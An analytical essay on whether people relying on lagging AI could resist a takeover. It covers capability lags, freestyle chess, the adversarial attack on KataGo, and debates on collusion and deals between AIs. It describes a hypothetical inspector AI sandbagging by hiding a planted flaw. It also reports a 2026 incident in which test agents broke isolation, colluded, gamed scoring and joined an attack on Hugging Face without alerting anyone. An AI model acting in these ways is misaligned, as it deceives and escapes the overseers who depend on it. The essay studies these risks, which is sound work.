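These averages probably understate how far the open models lag in two ways. First, the lag seems to be longer in computer security, one of the fields where defenders would most need to keep up. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking and computer security, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

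Open models also lag further behind on tests their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the questions may end up in its training data. An attack would be like a private test, because nobody could practise on it beforehand.

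### The models nobody outside can use

All these comparisons count only closed models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag that matters in a takeover argument is the lag behind the leading AI, which may well be a model that only its developer's employees have used.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared Anthropic's internal models with its public ones day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. If that scale is similar to the standard ECI, and 8 points correspond to about four months, a rough estimate of their lead is two and a half months.

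Someone who relied on open weights would be roughly four months behind the best public models and, because the two gaps add up, six and a half months behind the best model inside Anthropic. Kokotajlo feared that a lag of that size would be fatal, although he was thinking of an intelligence explosion, when each month would bring far more progress.

The hidden part of the gap may grow. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that staff at both companies worried that some models were too dangerous ever to release. Withholding such a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but leaves the public with older AI if the model itself is the attacker.

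Some proposals would limit the gap by law. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a laboratory may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the model should also be in public use for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Defenders would then have had the earlier model for at least three months before they faced its successor. But so would anyone who wanted to misuse it, and a model too dangerous to release could not be used for research.

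### Progress at twice the speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence that each month of lag now means a larger gap in capability than it used to. A small team spent 11 weeks on internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

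The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that many of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real work. METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted material that might help other developers.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, which would mean its lead is growing, or outsiders may just be unable to see the rivals' best models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue for a single jump in the spring and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models rule that out. People outside the company could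 therefore have known their lag in months quite accurately and still have underestimated how much less capable their AI was.

A doubled pace implies a much larger change in the research itself. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used for his army of copies, now works at METR, though not on this assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

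1. An AI's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. Only the methods have sped up, so they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power of their own. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, progress grows with the square root of the work. To go two to three times as fast, researchers need to do four to nine times as much.
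3. Easy discoveries come first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. That brings her estimate to about ten times.

She pictures each researcher living through ten working days for every day that passes outside. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

This affects the lag even if every laboratory eventually gets the same help. Suppose two companies are two months apart, and the leader doubles its pace six months before its rival does. In those six months the leader makes twelve months' progress at the old pace and the rival makes six, so the gap grows from two months' progress to eight. When the rival doubles its pace too, it needs four months to reach the point where the leader is now, so its lag has grown from two months to four even though it is now just as fast.

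Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But new discoveries also become harder to make, which slows progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

Falling prices partly make up for a lag. In September 2026, less than three months after the release of Claude Fable 5, Mozilla found that an open-weight model scored within two points of Fable 5 on an index of general ability, at 30 percent of the price. A defender with a fixed budget could run about three copies of the cheaper model for the price of one copy of Fable 5. When many copies can share the work, the extra copies may help more than a two-point higher score would.

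### Whose lag?

Since defenders have access to different models, no single figure describes how far humanity is behind.

Even the laboratory that built the leading AI can lag behind it, because it can't safely use a model it suspects to guard against that same model. Its lag is the age of the newest model it still trusts. If it finds a flaw in the latest model alone, it can go back a few months. If every model of the past year came from the same flawed training method, it may have to go back a year. The laboratory can also read the AI's records and switch off its computers, but it has to notice the danger while it can still do both.

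Among outsiders, rival laboratories are closest to the leading developer. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on the ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had been public for about seven weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 and that a model at the level of Fable 5.1 was about ten weeks behind. These companies' public models meet Kokotajlo's three-month condition, but he wanted the companies to meet it during an intelligence explosion, when the comparison that matters is between their internal models.

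A government's lag depends on what companies and other governments allow. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, found no delays to public models in Europe in the first five months of 2026. Companies did restrict several specialised models to selected organisations, including Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered to some defenders early. American export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and the widely available Fable. A country that relies on another country's closed models can go from almost no lag to several months overnight if it loses access and has to fall back on open-weight models.

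Defenders also need computing power to run their AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Most other governments could download a good open-weight model but could run far fewer copies than an American company could.

The public is furthest behind, and hospitals, water companies and small businesses are mostly in the same position. They can buy access to the best public models, but a company or a government can cut that off. Nobody can take away the open-weight models they have already downloaded. On current figures, those models are three to four months behind the best public ones in general ability and six to seven months behind in computer security. They are further behind whatever the laboratories have not released.

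## Do people with a weaker AI beat a stronger one?

A lag of a few months would matter less if people could make up for it by using their AI well. Games are a good source of evidence, because computers have been far better than people at chess for about twenty years and at Go for about ten, and players keep a record of every move. In chess, people working with an engine (a program that chooses moves) used to play slightly better than the engine alone, but the benefit shrank as engines improved. In Go, a program that loses to a novice learned to beat one far stronger than any human professional.

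### Two amateurs and three home computers

Freestyle chess lets players use any help they like, including engines, databases and other people. Two of the 43 entrants who started the main stage of a 2005 tournament were versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine in Abu Dhabi that most people expected to win. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the 16-processor version played alone and scored 3.5 points out of 8, while the 32-processor version had human help and scored 4. An unknown team called ZackS scored 6.5, a point more than anyone else.

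ZackS turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with ratings of 1685 and 1398. Chess ratings predict results from the difference between two players. With a lead of *D* points, the stronger player should score this share of the points:

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

A grandmaster rated 2500 would therefore expect to lose less than one point in a hundred games against Cramton. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the two amateurs beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5 to 1.5 in the final, even though Dobrov had computers and a colleague rated above 2600.

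The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran ordinary engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, on three home computers. For each move they usually picked at most three candidates, analysed different lines separately, and then compared the engines' evaluations of the best ones. They knew which kinds of position each engine evaluated poorly, and Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games online. In the decisive game they chose an opening that he had tried hundreds of times.

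Both sides in the final had people and engines, so the match showed only which team used its engines better. It did not show, as people often claim, that weak players with ordinary machines can beat the strongest machine. Hydra's poor score is more relevant, since most of its opponents had much less powerful computers. But eight games is a small sample, and the Hydra team partly blamed its larger version's result on software installed two days before the event.

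Suppose one engine is 100 rating points stronger than another, and a good human partner adds 40 points to either. A person with the weaker engine is then 60 points below the stronger engine alone and should score about 41 percent against it. A tournament in which every team pairs a human with the same engine would identify the best partner, but we could not learn from it how far apart the two engines are or how many points a partner adds.

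### What a human partner was worth

The best figures come from a 2014 tournament with 30 entrants, some of whom let an engine play by itself. Its director, Nickel (2014), reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of the 29 rounds, human-engine teams had scored 53.5 points to 42.5 against engines playing alone. That is 56 percent, or a lead of about 40 rating points. But the teams had played White, which has the advantage of moving first, more often than Black. If they had played both colours equally often, they would have scored about 54 percent, so the human partner added about 30 rating points. By chess programmers' usual rule of thumb, doubling a computer's speed added more, about 50 points.

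One set of games comes close to testing a weaker engine with a human against a stronger engine without one. Two entrants ran a private engine called Cryptic on machines with two chips of 16 or 20 cores each, while most other entrants had machines with four or six cores. Cryptic won 4 games against human teams, lost 4 and drew 22. Against all the other engines, the teams scored 58 percent. The teams' advantage disappeared when the opposing machine was powerful enough, although their human members may have kept them level with it.

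A game from the same tournament shows how a person with several engines can find more than the best engine alone. Black could have won with a queen check that prepared a rook sacrifice. Houdini, one of the top engines of the day, took 80 minutes on a four-core computer to begin favouring the check. Rybka 4, an older engine that had gone out of fashion, found the idea in five minutes. The human playing Black trusted engines that rated the position as a draw, and he missed the win. An older AI can therefore help against a newer one if the two miss different things and someone notices when the older one is right.

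Preparation also helped human teams. In 2007, Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing alone, came first of 112 in the preliminary stage of a freestyle tournament (ChessBase 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It came only sixth in the final, which the programmer Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, a chess master (Nickel 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Nickel noticed that human teams had a bigger advantage in events where they knew their opponents in advance and could study them.

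In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies the quality of chess moves, avoided the problem of who had played whom by using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the play. He compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008, the best years for human partners, with about as many by computers alone. The freestyle teams' advantage depended on the measure. They produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

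By 2017 the human teams' advantage had almost gone. After 20 rounds of that year's main freestyle event, a participant's table (Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*) showed an engine called Zor tied for first with 11.5 points, half a point ahead of the best human teams. Most entrants had drawn at least 85 percent of their games. Zor won the tournament, and the best human team came third. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines, nearly every game in recent world championship finals has also been a draw.

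### How a bad Go player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They didn't try to build a better player. They trained a program for the single purpose of beating KataGo:

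1. The attacking program started with no knowledge of Go and played against a frozen copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats.
2. It could ask the copy what KataGo would do in any position, but it couldn't look inside KataGo's network.
3. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won more games.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass when passing would end the game with KataGo behind. The team blocked this with a simple rule and then trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99 percent, and this estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring.

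Training this second attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined roughly 4,000 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes a good home computer more than an hour, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

Yet the attacker is terrible at Go. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at the game, beat it easily in both of the games listed on the team's web page *Human games*. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human who plays normally, and a human novice beats the attacker. The simple model of the race gives each side one number for its capability, so it cannot represent these results.

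A person could also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacking program's games and then played without a computer's help. He beat the top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server in 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. The attacking program had trained only against KataGo, and it won 6 percent of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero. Pelrine won six of his nine games against Leela Zero. The settings differed and nine games is a small sample, but he seems to have understood the strategy well enough to adapt it, which the program could not do.

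In the clearest case of people using a weaker AI to beat a stronger one, the weaker AI found a flaw in the stronger one and a person exploited it.

### Why the repairs failed

KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research, explains that such games rarely contain rings, so KataGo had too few examples to learn from. What it had learned about other surrounded groups didn't carry over to rings, although a human beginner can learn to see the danger in a few minutes.

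KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with rings, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others, each by training a new attacker against the repaired program. The second repair put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against the attacks. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models, in case the old kind had caused the weakness.

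| Repair | Positions the program examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used variations on the ring. Another attacker found a different flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attacker won 91 percent of its games when KataGo searched less deeply.

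The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round experiment 81 percent of the time when the program examined 512 positions per move, but 4 percent of the time when the program examined 4,096. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two kinds of network and cut the ring attack's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. However, they measured this on 24 games by the original attacker, and the earlier repairs had also worked against old attackers.

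Whether these results favour people depends on which side can practise against the other. A laboratory that suspects its leading AI could keep a frozen copy and train weaker systems to find the copy's blind spots before the AI attacks. The laboratory would have the same access as Wang's team, unless the AI had changed since the laboratory made the copy. But if an open-weight model guards a hospital's computers, an AI planning an attack could practise against that model in private, and the attacking AI would be far more capable than the program that beat KataGo.

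Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one unchanging attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. They suggest defences that keep learning while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. If defenders updated their AI often, an attacker would at least have to look for weaknesses in a system that kept changing.

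### How much is an extra knight worth?

Chess at odds, in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, gives some idea of how far people's greater resources could make up for their lesser skill.

In 2015 Komodo, then the top-rated chess engine, played the grandmaster Petr Neuman, who was rated 2464. According to ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (2015), Komodo started most of the games without two pawns, and the first two games were draws. The next year it gave smaller handicaps to Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and won 2.5–1.5. But in 2020, Chess.com reported, the grandmaster David Smerdon started each game a knight ahead and beat Komodo 5–1.

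Komodo was rated roughly 800 points higher than Smerdon, so without the handicap he could have expected to score about 1 percent of the match points. By the usual count (a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), each side normally starts with 39 points of material. The handicap left Komodo with 36, and this 8 percent material advantage raised Smerdon's score to 83 percent.

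Chess probably favours the side with more material more than a real conflict would. A player who is ahead can exchange pieces until the extra knight is nearly all that remains, and an engine can't build new pieces or persuade its opponent's to change sides. The engines in these matches also assumed that their opponents would find the best replies, so they didn't set the traps that catch humans. Developers have since trained versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero specially for odds games, and these do much better, especially when the human has little time. Pelrine's nine-stone game also shows that even an enormous head start may not protect a player from a trick it doesn't understand.

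### When the person is the weaker partner

Most work is less like a game, and many experiments have tested whether people and AI do it better together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone.

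The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. People who know a subject well can often tell when the AI has made a mistake, while those who know it less well overrule the AI when it is right.

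The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and in most of them people chose between options. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text or images, though there were few studies of this. In a later trial that fits the main pattern, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those who couldn't scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

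In all these experiments, the team used the same AI it was compared with. Defenders with a lagging AI would have to beat a better one, so the average result is discouraging for them. It also suggests that supervision can reduce accuracy as well as speed, since a person who must approve every response from a better-informed AI may add mistakes. Defenders could avoid this by letting their AI act alone, but only if they trusted it.

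### Elections and arguments

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, especially if the trained people work in teams with simple automated tools. This prediction tests part of their view. They accept that AI far outdoes people at chess but, according to the AI Futures Project's summary, they expect this only in simple games with few sources of error.

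Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still held in the latest results from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares language models with the public and with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. By 2026 the best models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20 percent behind the superforecasters. Extending the trend in a straight line, the institute projects that the models will match the superforecasters around the middle of 2027. A tie would not refute the prediction, which was only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better.

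They may be right because chance limits even a perfect forecaster, which has little to do with human talent. A common measure of a forecast is its squared error. If a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an average error of 0.7 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 has an average error of 0.22. Nearly all of that error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Barak and Edelman made a similar point about long-range plans. But nobody knows how much of the apparent chance in politics is really ignorance, and a forecaster with a tiny advantage can gain a great deal by using it thousands of times, as traders do.

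The persuasion half of the prediction looks weaker. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the cases where there was a difference. But the study tested changes in opinion, while the prediction was about actions that harm the person who takes them.

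An experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to that. People took a quiz for money while either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose particular answers, some of them wrong. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded, but Claude was more persuasive, even when the answer it recommended cost the quiz-taker money. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained persuaders with tools. The choice of models gives them little support, since both were far weaker than the best models of 2026.

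### A contest that may have only one round

All the games had fixed rules, and both players could see the whole board. KataGo's attacker had to win by placing stones. An AI trying to take over the world could use methods its opponents had never considered, and they might not know that it had started.

Winning most of the time also means less if there is only one attempt. The program that beat KataGo lost a huge number of practice games, without consequence, before it found the ring. Cramton and Stephen had experience from thousands of engine games. Defenders could prepare similarly with simulated attacks, but a simulation contains only the moves its designers thought of.

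However, needing to win may put the attacker at a disadvantage. A drawn game of chess gives each player half a point, but if an AI tries to take over and nobody wins, people keep control. In 2014 Cryptic scored at most half the points against human teams and won only 4 of 30 games. If defenders lost to a stronger AI at that rate, they would survive a single attempt 87 percent of the time. If the AI could try ten times with the same chance each time, they would survive all ten only about 24 percent of the time, so they would have to use the first failed attack to prevent the next. A takeover attempt might also be more like Go, where draws are extremely rare.

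## Would the weaker AI take the human side?

Freestyle chess players could count on their engines not to help the opponent, but people who rely on a weaker AI to resist a takeover have to consider whether it will change sides. If it does, the defenders lose its strength and the attacker gains it. Suppose the defenders' forces are worth 100 and the attacker's are worth 40. If 30 of the defenders' 100 turn out to be useless, the defenders still lead by 70 to 40. If those 30 change sides, the two sides are tied at 70. A helper that defects is therefore worse than no helper, and it may also know where the defences are weakest.

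The helper and the attacker could be the same system. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that organisations connect the best AI they can get to anything that makes money or saves lives, and replace it when a better one appears. An AI strong enough to threaten humanity would probably be the best one available, so it would already be running much of the economy. If so, people won't still have an older, safer AI in place unless somebody deliberately keeps it after better ones arrive.

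### Four ways a helper could fail

Suppose a government asks an older AI to inspect a software update that the leading AI has written for the country's power stations. The update contains a hidden flaw that would let the leading AI switch off the power. The older AI might approve it for several reasons:

- It has the same bad goals as the leading AI, because one company trained both in much the same way. The two systems don't need an agreement, since they already want the same thing.
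- It has different goals but expects a share of the gains if the leading AI wins.
- It quietly does poor work. It reports small faults that a human inspector might also notice, and leaves the one that matters.
- It is honest and does its best, but the leading AI has hidden the flaw too well.

A weaker AI might deliberately do poor work because it shares the leading AI's goals or because it expects a reward. In either case, people receive a clean report on a dangerous update, so they may be unable to tell what went wrong.

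The right response, however, depends on why the inspector didn't report the flaw. If it was honest and missed the flaw, people need a more capable inspector. If it was disloyal, a more capable inspector with the same loyalties would only be better at hiding them. A second inspector from the same company might catch an honest mistake, but it is much less likely to correct a fault that comes from the company's training methods.

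### Who would design the defences?

Much of the July 2025 exchange over Buterin's essay was about trust. Buterin wanted people to have AI that ran on their own machines and was loyal to them, alongside new defensive technologies. Kokotajlo replied that in the version of *AI 2027* that ends in takeover, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though the leading company thinks it has. He added that academics or smaller companies might discover in 2028 how to build a trustworthy human-level AI, but by then it would be too late, and the leading AI might have held them back with regulations and distractions.

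Another commenter thought that whether people could recognise a misaligned AI by then mattered more than whether they could build an aligned one. The leading AI would have to keep them from finding a reliable test for misalignment, perhaps for a long time. That might be easy for a vast superintelligence but hard for a system only somewhat more capable than people.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that the defences would come from AI, and that in this scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If an invention would stop the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He doubted that more competition would solve this, because even thousands of leading AI companies would all be using similar methods and data.

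Davidson asked whether the AIs could hold back without being caught. He imagined a company asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for a separate list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of misalignment and could train the AI to stop withholding ideas. He admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble and that it was unclear how much it would help.

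This comparison can only reveal omissions that the experts can notice. But an AI that wants to look loyal still has to offer at least the ideas that good experts would have had without it. An honest older AI could raise this minimum by writing a list too.

Kokotajlo thought the leading AI could make a show of funding defensive projects, while leaving out the ones that would stop it, without arousing much suspicion. He compared the AI to OpenAI. If the company's leaders cared a lot about preventing a few people from gaining enormous power, he argued, they would be spending money on better corporate governance and on lobbying to make it compulsory. Outsiders could point out that they weren't, but most people wouldn't take this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus on what the company should be doing.

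The researcher Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison understated the power of the AI's owners. He argued that a few charities can't do much to change OpenAI, but the government and most of civil society together could, and that a company whose whole staff wanted good defences would have that kind of influence over its AI. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been picturing a company whose leaders trusted the AI while a few junior employees feared it.

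So they ended up disagreeing more about whether the people in charge would be looking than about what a disloyal AI could hide. An older AI that warned of sabotage would have the same problem as the junior employees, since someone with authority would have to believe it over the newer system.

### Could people make a deal with one of the AIs?

Finnveden also worried about a world with several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one. He expected them to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

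A commenter called GideonF wasn't convinced, arguing that if there were three such AIs, one of them might prefer to help people defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources. As part of the AI coalition, it would get only a third. On these figures, even if the three AIs were certain to win together, an AI would do better to side with people if it thought they were at least 42 percent likely to keep their word (0.333 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.42). People would survive but keep only a fifth of future resources.

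Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, replied that people couldn't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they could neither check its intentions nor enforce its promises. It would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful. If they asked it for tools to verify that it would comply, it would rig the tools. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't be safe, since the AI could exploit bugs in the software that checked the proof, or predictable mistakes in how people understood it.

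Davidson was more hopeful, partly because only one AI has to inform on the others. He argued that people can make credible offers through courts and contracts, whereas an AI proposing a coup is planning to break the law and lie, so its partners have less reason to believe its promises. They also have reason to doubt it because revolutionaries often turn on one another once they have won.

He added that a small offer might be enough if the AI cares less about each additional gain. Suppose an AI would get 90 percent of its maximum possible satisfaction from the first 1 percent of the world's resources. A coup with an 80 percent chance of giving it everything would be worth 80 percent of that maximum on average, while a reliable offer of 1 percent would be worth 90 percent. An AI that values each additional gain equally would turn the offer down.

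Finnveden favoured making such offers but didn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. Even if people could avert one by credibly promising AIs a large share of the future, he thought it less than 50 percent likely that they would. The AIs might also arrange the coup so that each kept some bargaining power afterwards, which would let them avoid relying on promises. Once AIs passed a certain level of ability, people would probably be unable to judge which was telling the truth when two of them accused each other. Davidson replied that some evidence would be simple enough for anyone to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself off the company's computers.

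This debate was about superintelligences, but a weaker AI is no better able than people to enforce a promise from a much more capable system, which could cheat it of its share after the takeover. The bargain Yudkowsky described between an AI that designs a trap and an AI that checks for one also required the checker to be able to verify the designer's commitment. A weaker AI with its own goals may therefore have good reason to prefer a modest offer from people, though an offer would make no difference to one that already shared the stronger AI's goals.

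### Is collusion the default?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with one another and not with humanity. When Drexler challenged this kind of claim in 2022, Yudkowsky answered that if twenty entities far cleverer than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be arrogant to think people could prevent it. He argued that the AIs could predict one another's decisions well enough to cooperate, which people could not do.

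Rivalry alone doesn't prevent such cooperation, as another participant in that discussion pointed out. Suppose two AIs each want the whole universe, and each values getting it at 1 and not getting it at 0. If people shut both down, each gets 0. If the AIs defeat humanity and then toss a coin for the universe, each gets 0.5 on average, so both prefer the coin toss. It would be worthless to them only if each hated the other's victory as much as it wanted its own:

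0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

The calculation shows that two rival AIs can gain by working together, but not that they would gain more this way than one of them could by siding with people against the other.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler restates his argument that people can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish superintelligences. He thinks collusion is easy when a few similar systems talk freely, deal with one another repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse to join. It is hard when many different systems, some with opposing jobs, communicate little and would all have to take part. He argues that developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the second arrangement, because they get better answers when several systems compete to propose solutions and others compete to find fault with them.

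Drexler needs only one arrangement that works, so a critic can't refute him by describing AIs that collude under a different one. But a safe design helps defenders only if someone builds it and it stays as its designers intended. One reader who found Drexler's case convincing still thought it required careful design and large groups of AIs, and expected two superintelligences in an unrestricted debate to collude.

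Yudkowsky conceded more about weaker systems, which matter most to the aided baseline. He could believe that relatively weak AIs might not cooperate with one another, but he asked what people could do with them to stop a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker AIs could help design and test defences, and that people could start first and with far greater resources. So when the helpers are weaker than the attacker, the two men disagree mainly about whether the helpers would be useful enough.

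### The agents that found one another

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from the messages and from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

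The test's designers estimated that between 30 and 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, and agents given one of these looked for a way to cheat. Most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how the test was scored. They weren't trying to take over anything, but many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

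The agents also cooperated without bargaining. They shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. They explained this as helping their "peers" and the "collective". Davidson and Finnveden had discussed collusion as a trade in which each AI expects a share. If AIs cooperate this readily without expecting anything in return, a better offer from people may not be enough to separate them. However, an OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of the behaviour.

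No agent told a human. The investigators found between three and six that even considered it. If each of the 1,200 had independently had just a 1 in 400 chance of raising the alarm, at least one would have done so about 95 percent of the time:

1 − (399 ÷ 400)<sup>1,200</sup> ≈ 0.95

But the agents were not independent. About 95 percent were copies of a single unreleased research model, and the rest were mostly or entirely copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Using 1,200 copies of one model as guards is closer to having one guard than 1,200, at least in terms of whether any of them will speak up.

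The incident can be compared with the conditions in Drexler's argument:

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems have to take part | Many have to | About 1,200 communicated |
| Refusals | The plan survives them | One refusal ruins it | The attack went on when an agent declined to join |
| Similarity | The systems have similar histories and goals | They differ or have opposing jobs | Nearly all were copies of one model on the same kind of task |
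| Communication | They talk freely | They have few, narrow channels | They were supposed to be isolated but shared a message board |
| Repetition | They deal with one another repeatedly | Each makes a single decision | They worked together for several days |
| Shared knowledge | All of them understand the situation | Each knows only its own part | They pooled what they had learned |

Five of the six conditions favoured collusion, so Drexler could fairly say that he had warned against this kind of arrangement. The large number of agents should have made collusion harder but apparently didn't, because the attack didn't need all of them. The failure to restrict communication is more troubling for his argument, because OpenAI intended to restrict it and these agents were far less capable than the superintelligences he hopes to keep apart.

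Some agents showed signs of restraint. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email a real researcher to ask for access to some data, but first asked the other agents for consent. It dropped the plan after a third agent refused because it considered the email a form of manipulation. Agents that considered alerting people sometimes reasoned that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Their silence may therefore be weaker evidence about their loyalties than it appears from the numbers alone, though none of them looked for a way to alert people.

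The investigators then faced a small version of the aided baseline's problem. They couldn't have analysed all the material in their six days without AI, so they spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on having GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, analyse it. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have, and they couldn't be sure that the resulting account was fair.

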